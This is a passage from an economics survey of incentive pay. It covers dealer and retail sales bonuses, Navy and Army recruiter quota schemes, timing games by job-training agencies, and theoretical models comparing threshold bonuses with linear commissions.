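Sales of the large-bonus models barely changed on average, but the prepaid dealers responded in two opposite ways. Fewer of them finished the month just short of the 110% level. Some sold more and kept the bonus, while others fell much further short, apparently because they gave up on it and turned to the other group of models.

Most of the shift in effort seems to have gone toward the large-bonus models. Suppose a dealer is one car short of each bonus near the end of the month and has the time and money to pursue only one. The large bonus is worth $10,300 more than the small one, so steering customers toward the large-bonus models isn't worthwhile if it costs the dealer $15,000 in lost profit. Now suppose the dealer was paid both bonuses in advance and feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain. The difference between losing one bonus and losing the other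 now feels like $20,600, so the dealer steers customers toward the large-bonus models and gives up the smaller bonus, even though prepayment has made that bonus feel more important too.

If this explanation is right, dealers with no hope of keeping the large bonus should not have neglected the small-bonus models. Miller reports that the pattern reversed in months when a dealer sold no more than half of what the large bonus required. But those months made up only 11% of the total, and prepayment may itself have affected which dealers fell that far behind, so this evidence is only suggestive.

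Prepayment can also make dealers too cautious. Suppose a dealer must sell 35 cars to earn a bonus of $700 on each, and makes $3,000 per car before any bonus. With a steady approach, the dealer sells exactly 35. With a big promotion, the dealer is equally likely to sell 30, which earns no bonus, or 46. The promotion sells three more cars on average, which adds $9,000 in profit but lowers the expected bonus by $8,400. A dealer who cares only about average profit would choose the promotion, but one who was paid the $24,500 bonus in advance and hates to lose it would choose the steady approach. The manufacturer then sells fewer cars on average, even though the dealer is trying harder to keep the bonus.

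Pierce and colleagues think this helps explain why prepayment has worked better in laboratories than in real workplaces. In a typical laboratory task, people can avoid the loss only by working harder. They cite a review that found large average gains in laboratory tests and almost none in field tests. The review attributes part of the difference to small laboratory studies and to journals' preference for positive results.

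Both groups of dealers faced the same thresholds, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved under linear pay. But it does isolate the effect of making a threshold matter more to people without changing what they can earn. When people can game a plan, raising the stakes strengthens their incentive to game it as well as their incentive to work.

### A change in the rate can work as a goal

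Bunching can also appear where pay doesn't jump and workers can't shift sales. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied 103 menswear stores that a Chinese clothing company ran in 2016. Each store had a team of two to seven people, who earned commission on the store's total monthly sales. Each store's target was its sales in the same month of the previous year.

| Store's sales | Commission rate, as a multiple of the base rate | Lump sum on reaching this level |
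|---|---|---|
| Below target | 1.0 | None |
| Target to 130% | 1.5 | About $19 |
| 130% to 160% | 1.8 | None |
| Above 160% | 2.0 | None |

The lump sum, which includes the value of avoiding a small penalty, was about 3.5% of average monthly pay. At 130% and 160%, only the rate changed, which economists call a kink.

Standard theory predicts that teams will bunch at the target, where they earn a lump sum, but avoid finishing near the two kinks. A team willing to sell up to 130% of its target at the lower rate should be willing to sell more at the higher one, so each team should stop well below 130% or go well beyond it. If the burden of effort rises with the square of effort and luck doesn't affect sales, the rates in the table imply that no team would finish between about 118% and 142% of its target.

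Teams bunched at the kinks anyway. Kuhn and Yu looked at the last day of the month in stores that needed no more than about three days' worth of sales to reach a threshold. An unusually large share of these teams passed it by less than $100. The evidence was strong at the target and at 130% of it, and weaker at 160%. Kuhn and Yu found no such bunching when they ran the same test at sales levels where the rate did not change.

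Gaming is an unlikely explanation, because these salespeople served walk-in customers and had almost no way to move a sale to another day. The company also did not use the thresholds to decide whom to promote or keep. Kuhn and Yu conclude that teams treated the thresholds as shared goals. Pay slips labeled the four ranges "Standard", "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb", and team leaders often encouraged their staff to aim for the next threshold when it was within reach.

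Bunching was stronger in larger teams, which supports this. A larger team has more need of a common goal to get everyone working at once. If each person privately enjoyed reaching a threshold but decided alone how hard to work, bunching should be weaker in larger teams, where one person's effort makes less difference.

A threshold within reach on the last day also raised average sales that day, so the goals brought in extra work overall. But bunching at a kink means that some teams stopped just when the next sale would have paid them more than the last, so a goal can also give people a reason to stop once they reach it.

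Recognition alone can have a similar effect. Larkin's *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star* studied an award that a leading software vendor gave each year to the top 10% of its salespeople. Winners received no cash, only recognition such as a company-wide email from the chief executive and a gold star on their business cards. The vendor told salespeople how close they were to the cutoff, and Larkin used this information and their commission plan to estimate how much money the award was worth to them. If a company replaces its bonuses with linear pay but still announces who has passed a threshold, people may therefore keep working toward that threshold, and perhaps gaming it.

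## Quotas in public agencies: military recruiters and job-training centres

Government agencies rarely pay their staff a commission, but many set quotas and reward people for meeting them. The US Navy did this with its recruiters from 1979 until the late 1980s. Under a scheme called the Freeman Plan, recruiters earned points for each person they enlisted. Those who earned enough points over a year received a medal, a longer posting ashore or a promotion.

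### The Freeman Plan

Oken and Asch (1997), in *Encouraging Recruiter Achievement*, set out the plan's rules. The points for each contract depended on whether the recruit had finished high school and on the recruit's score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which the services divide into categories:

| Test category | High school graduate | Non-graduate |
|---|---|---|
| I (highest) | 116 | 100 |
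| II | 107 | 90 |
| IIIA | 100 | 85 |
| IIIB | 90 | 65 |
| IV | 70 | Not listed |

The Navy most wanted high school graduates in categories I to IIIA, which cover the upper half of test scores. If a recruit dropped out before reporting for duty, even months after signing, the recruiter lost the points.

The points worked like a piece rate, but the prizes came in steps. After 12 months, the Navy looked at a recruiter's average monthly points:

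| Monthly average | Total over 12 months | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3,600 | Certificate, worth one point toward promotion |
| 350 | 4,200 | Medal, worth two points toward promotion |
| 400 | 4,800 | Option to extend recruiting duty |
| 525 | 6,300 | Promotion |

Recruiters valued the extension because it kept them on shore, and many came from occupations that required long periods at sea.

A recruiter who averaged at least 300 points received a prize and started a new 12-month cycle. If she fell short, the Navy recalculated her average each month over the latest 12 months until it reached 300. The plan also set a quota of two new contracts on average over a two-month period. Recruiters who stayed below it for four months, despite warnings and help, faced a transfer.

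These rules gave recruiters in different positions very different incentives. Suppose a recruiter has 3,300 points after 11 months. Three more graduates in category IIIA would earn her the certificate, so she has good reason to hurry. A colleague with 3,700 points has already earned the certificate and needs five such graduates to get the medal instead. If the colleague can't find five this month, she gains by delaying her next contract so that it counts toward her new cycle.

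A recruiter with 2,400 points has no chance of a prize this month. But each new month in her average replaces the same month of the previous year, so a good month still helps her if it replaces a bad one. The rolling average gave recruiters who were behind more reason to keep trying than a sales count that resets to zero would have.

### Before and after the prize

In *Do Incentives Matter?*, Asch (1990) studied how recruiters responded to the plan from April to August 1986. The data came from Chicago, according to RAND's summary of a companion report, *Navy Recruiter Productivity and the Freeman Plan* (Asch, 1990).

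Recruiters generally signed more people as they neared the date when they could win a prize. But those with high past output, who were more likely to win, signed fewer as it approached. Recruiters signed markedly fewer people immediately after winning.

Barfield (1993), in *An Analysis of Enlisted Navy Recruiter Productivity and Incentive Programs*, summarizes the Chicago results a little differently, saying that successful recruiters kept a fairly stable pace until they won instead of slowing down beforehand. In both accounts, they didn't join the rush before the prize date.

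Five months of data don't cover any recruiter's full 12-month cycle, so the results must rely partly on comparing recruiters at different stages of their cycles, who may differ in ability. For example, recruiters who miss a prize remain eligible month after month, so weak recruiters should be overrepresented among those eligible at any given time. But this would make output near the prize date look lower, so it can't explain why output rose.

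### Slack, exhaustion or too few applicants

The fall after a prize could mean that recruiters eased off, were worn out or had run out of people to sign up.

Recruiters would have had reason to ease off at the start of a new cycle, because the next prize was a year away. If they were as impatient as the office-equipment sellers in the model by Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir, a contract in the first month of a cycle would be worth about 35% as much to them as one in the twelfth. Effort would drop when a new cycle began and rise as the next prize approached, even if nobody was tired. Barfield reports a similar interpretation, that recruiters may have valued leisure more than a better prize.

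Exhaustion should mainly affect recruiters who had to rush to reach their prize, and it should pass once they have rested. If the next prize is far off, that could keep output low for months. Researchers would need to follow winners well into their next cycle to tell these explanations apart.

Recruiters could also have used up their supply of applicants, because they had some control over when people signed. The Navy let recruits sign a contract and report for duty up to a year later, and the recruiter's points counted toward the month of signing. A recruiter who was short of a prize in May could therefore press a high school senior to sign then instead of in July. Signing people early could account for both the rise before the prize and the fall after it. Barfield also mentions stockpiling, in which recruiters put off signing likely recruits early in the cycle and sign them near the end.

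The Navy's rule on dropouts gave recruiters another reason to sign people late in a prize cycle. The Navy deducted points in the month recruits dropped out rather than the month they signed. If someone signed in month 12 and dropped out in month 14, the recruiter had already used those points to win a prize, and the deduction fell in the next cycle. This made applicants who might drop out more attractive just before a prize date.

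The recruiters who slowed down while they were ahead provide the best evidence of slack. They had not rushed, so they had less reason to be tired or short of applicants. On average, output fell after the prize, whereas it should have risen if they had been saving contracts for the next cycle. Slack therefore probably explains some of the fall, though pull-in could explain much of it among recruiters who had only just won.

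Pull-in could do harm even if it didn't reduce the total number of recruits. The Navy needed a steady supply of people to fill its training classes, and Oken and Asch report that some recruiters submitted contracts when it helped them win an award instead of when the Navy needed the recruits.

### Recruits who were easier to sign

The plan gave recruiters only a modest reason to look for the best people. A recruiter earned 348 points for three graduates in category I and 350 for five in category IV. If she could sign two people from category IV in the time it took to find one from category I, she would earn 140 points instead of 116 by signing the weaker recruits.

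According to Barfield's summary, recruiters who did well under the plan generally signed more high-quality than low-quality people. But those who did well early in the cycle were more inclined to sign lower-quality people for the rest of it. Their lead may have made them less willing to spend time on difficult candidates. Every contract also counted equally toward the quota, so they could meet it by signing whoever was easiest to sign.

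Asch recommended shortening the prize cycle and widening the difference in points between high- and low-quality recruits. These changes would work better together. A shorter cycle would bring the next prize closer, but it would also give recruiters less time to win over people with other choices. At the Swedish electronics chain, daily quotas led salespeople toward cheaper goods, and frequent prize dates could similarly lead recruiters toward applicants who are ready to sign. A larger reward for high-quality recruits would counteract this.

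The Navy instead dropped the plan. Staff told Oken and Asch they worried about badly timed contracts and about recruiters who collected points by signing many low-quality applicants. They also thought the plan was unfair because every recruiter needed the same number of points, even though some areas had far more willing recruits than others. These accounts explain the Navy's decision but don't measure how common the problems were.

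Barfield argues that recruiters in difficult areas thought they couldn't win the prizes and may have given up. As support, Barfield cites a regression for 1988 and 1989 in which districts with higher goals had fewer contracts per recruiter. This evidence is weak because a district's total goal may be higher only because the district is larger, without each recruiter's job being harder.

### How the Army changed its deadlines

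The Army had similar trouble with timing under Program 300, which ran from 1982 to 1994. Recruiters could win an award by earning enough points within any six consecutive months. Extra points counted toward the next award, so a recruiter who had just won still gained from every contract.

But the Army also gave points for meeting a monthly quota, and in 1993 and 1994 it added points for meeting a quarterly one. Oken and Asch note that this made strong recruiters more likely to spread their contracts over the three months to earn both sets of points. Recruiters also earned points for referring people to colleagues who handled specialist jobs, and audits found that some used these points to win awards without meeting their own quotas. The Army stopped rewarding referrals.

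In its next plan, the Army removed the time limits on earning awards and replaced individual quotas with quotas for whole recruiting stations. It did so because as many as 80% of its battalions were missing their monthly quotas while the Army as a whole was getting enough recruits for the year. This was partly because headquarters could set a battalion's quota 5% to 15% above the number of recruits needed, to allow for dropouts and other surprises. The Army abandoned the plan within about three years and went back to individual quotas.

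### Choosing when to count a trainee

Recruiters could influence when someone signed a contract. Job-training agencies could improve their results more easily, by choosing the day on which a trainee's outcome counted.

Under the Job Training Partnership Act, which governed the main federal training program for poor Americans in the 1980s and 1990s, local agencies could earn extra money by meeting performance standards. One standard was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the agency officially ended their enrollment, which it could do up to 90 days after the training finished. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) studied how agencies timed this decision.

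An invented example shows how much the date can matter. Ten people finish training on the same day, and four of them already have jobs. Over the next 90 days, three others find work and one of the original four loses theirs.

| When the agency records the outcome | Share with a job |
|---|---|
| Everyone on the last day of training | 40% |
| Everyone 90 days later | 60% |
| Each person at the most favorable time | 70% |

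The agency reaches 70% without getting any additional trainees into jobs. It immediately ends the enrollment of anyone who has a job and keeps everyone else enrolled until they find work or the 90 days run out.

Agencies could also choose whether to record jobless trainees before the program year ended or hold them over to the next. An agency that had comfortably met its standard could record them early, still meet the standard, and start the next year without them. An agency that was only just meeting the standard did better to hold them over. These choices resemble the pull-in and push-out of sales, except that agencies were shifting unsuccessful outcomes between years.

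Courty and Marschke found that job-training agencies timed their reports to increase their awards, and that this gaming made the training less effective. This suggests that gaming took up staff time and attention that could have gone to trainees.

Replacing the standard with a fixed payment for each trainee who has a job would remove the reason to move failures between years. But an agency would still gain by recording each trainee at the most favorable time within the 90 days. To prevent that, the government has to fix the date on which it checks each trainee's employment.

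### A proposed piece rate for Navy recruiters

By the 2010s, Navy recruiters typically had an individual quota of one recruit a month, after subtracting dropouts. They received a salary based on rank and years of service, plus $450 a month because recruiting is a difficult assignment. Recruiters who exceeded the quota got at most an occasional award. *Performance Based Incentives for Military Recruiters* (Arkes, Cunha and Myung, 2017) proposed paying recruiters for each high-quality recruit, defined as someone who scores above 50 on the qualification test and has a high school diploma or is on track to get one.

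Recruiters and their managers answered a survey in early 2013. Recruiters were asked whether they would accept $250 a month instead of $450 in return for a payment per high-quality recruit. The first offer was $50 per recruit, and anyone who refused an offer got a higher one, up to $300.

A recruiter who accepts $50 per recruit gives up $200 a month, so she needs four recruits a month to break even. Unless she likes risk, accepting implies that she expects to sign at least four. The method therefore lets researchers infer the minimum number recruiters think they could sign, without asking them to predict it directly.

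| Payment per recruit | Recruits a month needed to break even | Recruiters who would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4 | 14.4% |
| $100 | 2 | 45.4% |
| $150 | 1.33 | 52.0% |
| $200 | 1 | 64.7% |
| $250 | 0.8 | 68.6% |
| $300 | 0.67 | 79.7% |

More than a third of the recruiters refused $200, although accepting it would have left them no worse off if they met their quota. But the Navy's recruiters averaged only about 0.75 high-quality recruits a month. At that rate, accepting would have cost a recruiter about $50 a month, which makes the refusals less surprising.

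The survey also asked whether existing awards motivated recruiters to sign an extra person each month. For each kind of award, most recruiters answered "sometimes", "rarely" or "never", and managers had more faith in the awards than recruiters did. Both groups thought extra time off worked better. The Navy could therefore give recruiters time off for each person they sign if it considers cash inappropriate.

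#### How large the saving might be

If each recruiter signed more people, the Navy could meet its needs with fewer recruiters. The paper's abstract gives an estimated saving of 14.7% in recruiter personnel costs, or over $40 million a year. The body of the paper gives a much larger figure for the $50 payment, $94.1 million a year, or 28% of estimated current costs of $336.5 million.

That calculation assumes that the 14.4% of recruiters who accepted $50 would each sign four people a month and the rest would each sign one every two months. The Navy could then get 34,000 recruits a year with about 2,800 recruiters instead of 3,825. The payments would cost only about $1.7 million, and almost all the saving would come from employing fewer recruiters.

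Arkes and colleagues call their assumptions conservative, and the one about recruiters who refused the offer probably is. But the saving depends on a seventh of the sales force supplying more than half of all recruits, at over five times the current average rate. If these recruiters each signed two recruits a month instead of four, with the other assumptions unchanged, the Navy would need about 3,960 recruiters, more than it has now. The saving disappears if they sign fewer than about 2.1 a month.

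Accepting the offer also doesn't show that someone would work harder. A recruiter who already signs four people a month could accept $50 and change nothing. Someone else might accept only because they want the Navy to introduce bonuses, since the choice was hypothetical and an unrealistic answer had no consequences.

Recruiters in the same area also compete for the same young people. One recruiter may be right that she could sign four a month if her colleagues carried on as before, but they could not all sign four if there weren't enough applicants. The calculation assumes that recruiters took this competition into account. The survey took place when unemployment was high, which may have made recruits seem easier to find.

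The respondents may not be typical either. The survey went to about 2,560 recruiters in the 20 districts that agreed to take part, and only 308 (about 12%) completed it. The Navy did not let the researchers collect information on respondents' backgrounds or districts, so they couldn't check whether these 308 resembled the rest. Recruiters who were confident of earning a bonus may have been more interested in a survey about bonuses.

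Under a piece rate, recruiters might exaggerate the qualifications of ineligible people, although a quota also gives them a reason to do that. They might also stop helping one another, and those in difficult areas would earn less for the same effort. Some respondents objected on moral grounds to being paid like salespeople. Arkes and colleagues recommend that any recruiting force test a piece rate in a randomized experiment before adopting it.

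## When theory favours a bonus over linear pay

Sales rose at the drug company after it dropped its bonus, but the simulation suggested that the office-equipment company should keep its bonuses. In economic theory, which form of pay is better depends largely on whether the worker sees her results as she goes and whether the firm must pay her some minimum.

### Why the same rate for every sale can be best

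A threshold can sometimes get a worker to put in exactly the effort the firm wants without exposing her to any risk. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a worker whose output is her effort plus luck, where luck is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the firm wants an effort of 1. It pays a fixed wage for any output of at least 1 and penalizes anything less. A worker who puts in 1 always reaches the threshold, so she bears no risk. If she puts in 0.9, she falls short 10% of the time, and the firm then knows that she slacked. If the penalty is large enough, she puts in 1.

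This works because she chooses her effort before she knows her luck. If she knew her luck first, she would put in only the effort she still needed, which would be 0.4 if her luck were 0.6, and 0.5 on average. The firm could bring her average effort back to 1 by raising the threshold to 1.5, but her effort would then vary from 0.5 to 1.5. That is more of a burden than a steady 1 if each extra bit of effort is harder for her than the last.

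Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, studied workers who can adjust like this. Their argument for linear pay has four main premises:

- The worker chooses her effort many times during the period and sees her results as they come in.
- The job stays the same. Effort costs her as much and achieves as much on the last day as on the first, whatever has happened in between.
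- Her attitude to risk doesn't depend on her earnings so far. If she would give up $20 to avoid a certain gamble after a bad month, she would also give up $20 to avoid it after a good one. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion.
- The firm bases her pay on her total for the period.

Edmans and Gabaix also list technical conditions in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*. Effort must cost the worker something equivalent to money, luck must follow a normal distribution, and the worker must be able to adjust her effort continuously.

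Under these assumptions, the firm faces the same problem every day, because past sales don't change the job and past earnings don't change how the worker feels about risk. The best reward per sale is therefore the same every day, and the worker's pay for the period is that rate times her total sales, regardless of when she made them.

A small calculation shows what an uneven rate costs. As in the three-month example, a seller puts in an effort of *s* if each sale is worth *s* to her, which costs her *s*²/2. Suppose this adds *s* to the day's sales. Unlike the seller in that example, she dislikes risk, and the firm has to make up for the risk in her pay. The daily gain for the firm and the seller together is:

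*s* − *s*²/2 − *r* × variance of sales × *s*²/2

Here *r* measures how much she dislikes risk. If *r* times the variance is 1, the best rate is 0.5 and the gain is 0.25 a day. Suppose that under a threshold bonus a sale is worth 1 to her on half of the days and nothing on the rest. Her average effort is the same, but the gain is zero, because on the days when she works, the costs of effort and risk equal what she produces.

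Holmstrom and Milgrom think linear pay does well partly because a worker with many choices can exploit a complicated pay plan. The sellers in the field studies did this by delaying orders after they met a quota.

The second premise is doubtful for a sales force, since customers may be much easier to persuade in some months than in others. But the more important problem is that linear pay has no minimum. With bad enough luck, a linear plan with a low salary can leave the seller owing the firm money, and firms rarely charge sellers for a bad quarter.

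### Paying for the best evidence of effort

Economists say a worker has limited liability when the firm cannot pay them less than some minimum, such as zero or the minimum wage. This changes the comparison between bonuses and commissions because the firm cannot offset generous rewards for good results by taking money back after bad ones.

Suppose a seller decides at the start of a quarter whether to work hard or coast. To her, the extra effort of working hard is as bad as losing $600. She cares about her average pay, not how much it varies, and the firm can't deduct anything from her salary.

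| Sales in the quarter | Chance if she coasts | Chance if she works hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 10% | 40% |

Hard work raises her average sales from one to two, so a commission has to be at least $600 per sale to make it worthwhile. A seller who works hard then earns $1,200 on average. A bonus for three sales has to be at least $2,000, because hard work raises her chance of earning it by 30 percentage points. She collects it 40% of the time, so it costs the firm only $800 on average:

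| Plan | Smallest amount that makes her work | Average cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on every sale | $600 per sale | $1,200 |
| Bonus for at least one sale | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| Bonus for at least two sales | $1,500 | $1,050 |
| Bonus for three sales | $2,000 | $800 |

The bonus for three sales is cheapest because a seller who coasts rarely earns it. The commission pays a coasting seller $600 on average, and the firm has to offer a hard worker that much on top of her cost of effort, or she would coast as well. For any of the bonuses, the average cost is:

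cost of effort ÷ (1 − chance of the bonus if she coasts ÷ chance if she works hard)

A bonus is therefore cheap when it rewards a result that is strong evidence of effort. A single sale is weak evidence, and the table shows that a bonus for making one costs the firm much more than the commission does.

Without the floor, it wouldn't matter in this example whether the firm used linear pay or a bonus. The firm could pay $600 per sale and charge the seller $600 a quarter for the job, or pay the $2,000 bonus and charge her $200. Either way, a hard worker would cost the firm $600. This is also why linear pay did so well in the three-month example once the firm could cut the salary.

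Dai and Jerath (2016), in *Impact of Inventory on Quota-Bonus Contracts with Rent Sharing*, cite Kim (1997) and Oyer (2000) among the economists who explained bonuses through limited liability, which means the seller's pay can't fall below a floor. In Oyer's model, as they restate it, the seller also is indifferent to risk and earns more than she could elsewhere. If a best plan exists, it puts all the incentive pay into one bonus for reaching a quota. The firm sets the quota where slightly more effort raises the chance of reaching it by the largest percentage.

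Sometimes no best plan exists. When luck follows a normal distribution, as many models assume, that percentage keeps growing as the quota rises. The firm can therefore always save money by raising both the quota and the bonus, even when the seller has almost no chance of earning the bonus.

Dai and Jerath show that limited stock can solve this problem. A firm can't observe demand beyond its stock, so it sets the quota at the stock level and pays the bonus if the seller sells out. If the firm also chooses how much to stock, the chance of selling out equals a unit's cost divided by its price. For a product that costs the firm $60 and sells for $100, the seller would earn her bonus 60% of the time.

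A seller who dislikes risk would want a different plan. In Holmström's version of the two-effort problem, where pay has no floor, the firm gives some reward for every result that suggests effort and some penalty for every result that suggests coasting. How much each result pays depends on the strength of the evidence and on how the worker values money. If her well-being rises with the logarithm of her pay, then pay in the table's example rises with:

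1 − (chance of the result if she coasts ÷ chance if she works hard)

This equals −3 for no sales, −0.5 for one, 0.33 for two and 0.75 for three. The first sale therefore adds six times as much to her pay as the third, almost the reverse of a bonus for three sales. Theory thus favours a single large bonus only if pay has a floor and the seller can tolerate getting nothing 60% of the time.

The case for a bonus also assumes that the seller chooses her effort only once. If she can adjust it and sees halfway through the quarter that she won't reach three sales, the bonus gives her no reason to continue.

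### When the hardest customer comes last

Schöttner's *Optimal Sales Force Compensation in Dynamic Settings* combines the floor on pay with a seller who sees her results as she goes. She meets customers one after another, decides each time whether to work hard, and doesn't mind risk. The firm wants her to work hard with every customer but sees only total sales at the end.

Whether theory favours a bonus over linear pay depends on how hard it is to motivate the seller with each customer. Schöttner measures this difficulty as the cost of effort divided by how much effort raises the chance of a sale, which is the smallest extra pay per sale that makes the effort worthwhile.

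Suppose a seller has two customers, and working hard raises her chance of a sale from 25% to 50% with each. The effort costs her $50 with one customer and $75 with the other, perhaps because she is tired. For hard work to be worthwhile, a sale has to be worth at least $200 to her with the easier customer and $300 with the harder one.

If the harder customer comes last, the best plan is a commission of $300 per sale. The seller must earn at least $300 from selling to that customer, whether or not the first one bought. That sale could be her first or her second, so the firm has to pay at least $300 for each. This is more than it needs to pay for effort with the first customer, but any cut would stop her working with the second in some cases. A seller who works hard makes one sale on average, so the plan costs an average of $300.

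If the harder customer comes first, the firm can spend less by offering a $200 commission per sale and a $200 bonus for selling to both customers. A sale to the first customer earns the salesperson $200 and a 50% chance of the bonus, so it is worth $300 on average. If she doesn't make that sale, the commission is still enough to make her work with the second customer. The plan costs $250 on average, compared with $300 for a commission alone.

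The commission remains best with any number of customers if the last is the hardest. A customer is hard here if the seller's effort makes little difference to whether they buy, so a hard customer can still be likely to buy. For example, a well-known product may sell easily with little effort from the seller.

When the first customer is the hardest and the last is the next hardest, Schöttner's best plan adds a bonus for selling to every customer. This can lead to absurd plans. Suppose there are ten customers, and the seller will work hard only if a sale is worth $300 to her with the first and $200 with each of the others. If she works hard, each customer has a 50% chance of buying. The best plan is a $200 commission and a $51,200 bonus for selling to all ten. She has a 1 in 1,024 chance of earning the bonus, so it costs the firm $50 on average, while raising the commission to $300 would cost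 $500. No sensible seller would work harder with her first customer for such a small chance of a bonus, and few firms would want to risk having to pay it. But a bonus can still usefully motivate early effort, when the seller has a chance of earning it.

Two assumptions behind the result often fail. One is that the firm wants the seller to work hard in every situation. Schöttner notes that if a sale isn't valuable enough to justify this, the firm may do better with only a bonus, or only a salary, and accept that a seller who starts badly will give up.

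The other is that the firm sees nothing until the end. If the firm in the example could see which customer bought, it could pay $200 for a sale to the easier one and $300 for a sale to the harder one. That would cost $250 on average even with the harder customer last, so the plain commission would no longer be best. Most of the companies in the field studies recorded sales at least monthly, so they could have paid different rates at different times. But sellers at the drug company could have moved orders into whichever month paid the higher rate, which can't happen in Schöttner's model because customers buy when the seller meets them or not at all.

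### A bonus that the standard method misses

Economists often compare pay plans with a shortcut called the first-order approach. Under a given plan, a worker chooses the level of effort that leaves her best off. That level can be hard to find directly, so researchers look for a point where slightly more or less effort would make no difference to her. On a graph of her well-being against effort, the curve is flat there, as it is at the top of a rounded hill.

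Jiang (2025), in *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, shows that the shortcut can miss the best plan when the hill comes to a sharp point. In one example, sales equal effort plus luck, which follows an exponential distribution, so it is never negative, and averages 1. An effort of *a* costs the seller *a*²/2, and she takes the job only if it is worth at least 1 to her after that cost. Her pay can't fall below zero.

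Suppose the firm pays a bonus of 1.5 for sales of at least 1:

| Effort | Chance of the bonus | What the job is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 100% | 0.90 |

She picks an effort of exactly 1, because just below 1 more effort raises her chance of the bonus by enough to be worthwhile, and beyond 1 she is already certain to get it. Average sales are 2 and the firm pays her 1.5, so it keeps 0.5.

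The best linear plan pays about 0.73 per unit, and the seller's effort is also about 0.73. Average sales are 1.73, and the firm keeps 0.464. The bonus earns the firm about 8% more. No plan of any shape can earn the firm more than the bonus, because the seller's effort of 1 under the bonus produces the largest possible combined gain, and she gets only the minimum she would accept.

The shortcut rules out every bonus of this kind. Wherever the curve is flat, her expected bonus equals her effort, *a*, so the job is worth *a* − *a*²/2 to her. That is never more than 0.5, and she won't work for less than 1. A researcher who relied on the shortcut would therefore choose a commission.

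Jiang proposes starting instead from the combinations of effort and well-being that a plan could produce, then checking whether a bonus can deliver the best of them. This method finds a best bonus wherever the shortcut correctly finds one, and in some cases where the shortcut fails. Oyer's model and the inventory model were both solved with the shortcut, so a bonus may be best more often than their results suggest.

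However, the example doesn't show that bonuses usually beat commissions. It works only if a given effort guarantees a minimum level of sales, which few salespeople can count on. The seller in the example also earns the bonus every time, whereas the drug company's sellers usually missed theirs.

The result also depends, as Holmström's perfect threshold does, on the seller choosing her effort before she sees her luck. If she saw it first, she would do nothing whenever luck alone brought sales of 1, which happens 37% of the time, and otherwise just enough to reach the quota. Her average effort would fall from 1 to about 0.37. The firm would still pay her 1.5 every time, but sales would average 1.37, so it would lose about 0.13 on average. Under the linear plan, her effort would stay at 0.73 and the firm would still keep 0.464.

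### When it pays to tolerate some gaming

*Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (Lauzier, 2021) shows that whether a firm should remove every incentive to game a pay plan depends on how the cost of gaming rises with the amount. In the model, an entrepreneur works on a project, sees the profit, and can then make it look larger by secretly borrowing money and adding it to the business. The financier sees only the reported profit.

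If each dollar of faked profit costs the entrepreneur the same amount to fake, the best contract gives the entrepreneur no reason to fake any. Suppose that under some contract an entrepreneur with a middling profit would spend $1,000 faking a good one to collect $3,000. The financier could instead pay $2,000 for a middling profit reported honestly. The entrepreneur would be as well off and have the same reason to work, and nobody would waste $1,000 on faking.

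This doesn't always work if large fakes cost disproportionately more than small ones. Consider a seller whose results in a quarter can be poor, fair or good:

| Result | Chance if she coasts | Chance if she works hard |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 20% |
| Fair | 10% | 10% |
| Good | 30% | 70% |

Hard work costs her $1,200. Making a result look one step better costs her $1,000, and making a poor result look good costs her $4,000. To prevent all gaming, the firm can pay at most $1,000 more for each step, and so at most $2,000 more for a good result than for a poor one. Hard work raises her chance of a good result by 40 percentage points, so it would earn her only $800 more on average. Since that is less than hard work costs her, she coasts.

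With a bonus of $3,000 for a good result and nothing otherwise, working hard brings her an extra $1,200, just enough to make the effort worthwhile. When her result is fair, she spends $1,000 on faking a good one. When it is poor, faking would cost $4,000, more than the bonus, so she doesn't do it. She therefore fakes results only 10% of the time.

If a fair result is worth $5,000 to the firm and a good one $10,000, the firm keeps an average of $5,100 after pay under the bonus plan, and at most $3,500 under a plan without gaming. If results were fair much more often, the firm would pay for many more fakes, and tolerating them would make less sense.

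If faking two steps cost only $2,000, sellers with poor results would fake good ones too. Hard work would then bring in only $800 more, as it does under the plan that prevents gaming, and the firm would gain nothing from the bonus.

In this example, hard work mainly turns poor results into good ones. Lauzier's illustration with three possible results is less convincing, because effort there turns middling results into good ones. A worker with a middling result can always fake one step up, so she ends up with at least the pay for a good result minus the cost of faking that step. Tolerating gaming therefore doesn't widen the gap that gives her a reason to work. Lauzier's general finding, which covers a continuous range of profits, doesn't depend on this illustration.

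Preventing all gaming requires the greatest sacrifice when small lies have almost no downside for the person telling them. Lauzier describes an earlier model by Crocker and Slemrod (2007) in which only completely flat pay removes every reason to lie, but flat pay also gives people no reason to work.

These models do little to justify the gaming in the field studies. In Lauzier's model, faking a dollar of profit costs the entrepreneur at least a dollar, but the software vendor's salespeople often gamed their plan with discounts that the vendor paid for. Holmström concludes from 25 years of work on incentives that strong financial rewards inside firms are often harmful, citing Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Weakening incentives of any shape reduces the reason to game, and may be the better choice when the firm can't tell how much gaming is going on.

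### Why overconfident workers choose steeper plans

A firm may also choose a pay plan because of the people it attracts. Larkin's study of the software vendor had shown how costly an accelerating commission can be, which raised the question of why firms use one. Larkin and Leider (2011), in *Incentive Schemes, Sorting and Behavioral Biases of Employees*, tested whether overconfident people prefer non-linear pay.

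Researchers paid 179 people in a laboratory at Harvard to multiply two-digit numbers by one-digit numbers for nine rounds of 150 seconds. The score was the number of right answers minus half the number of wrong ones. After three rounds of practice, 138 of the participants chose before each round between $0.30 a point and an accelerating plan. The researchers assigned the plans at random to the other 41.

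The accelerating plan depended on a participant's best score in the first two rounds. For someone whose best score was 20, the plans paid:

| Score | Linear plan | Accelerating plan |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | $5.10 | $3.40 |
| 21 | $6.30 | $5.25 |
| 22 | $6.60 | $7.70 |
| 26 | $7.80 | $13.00 |

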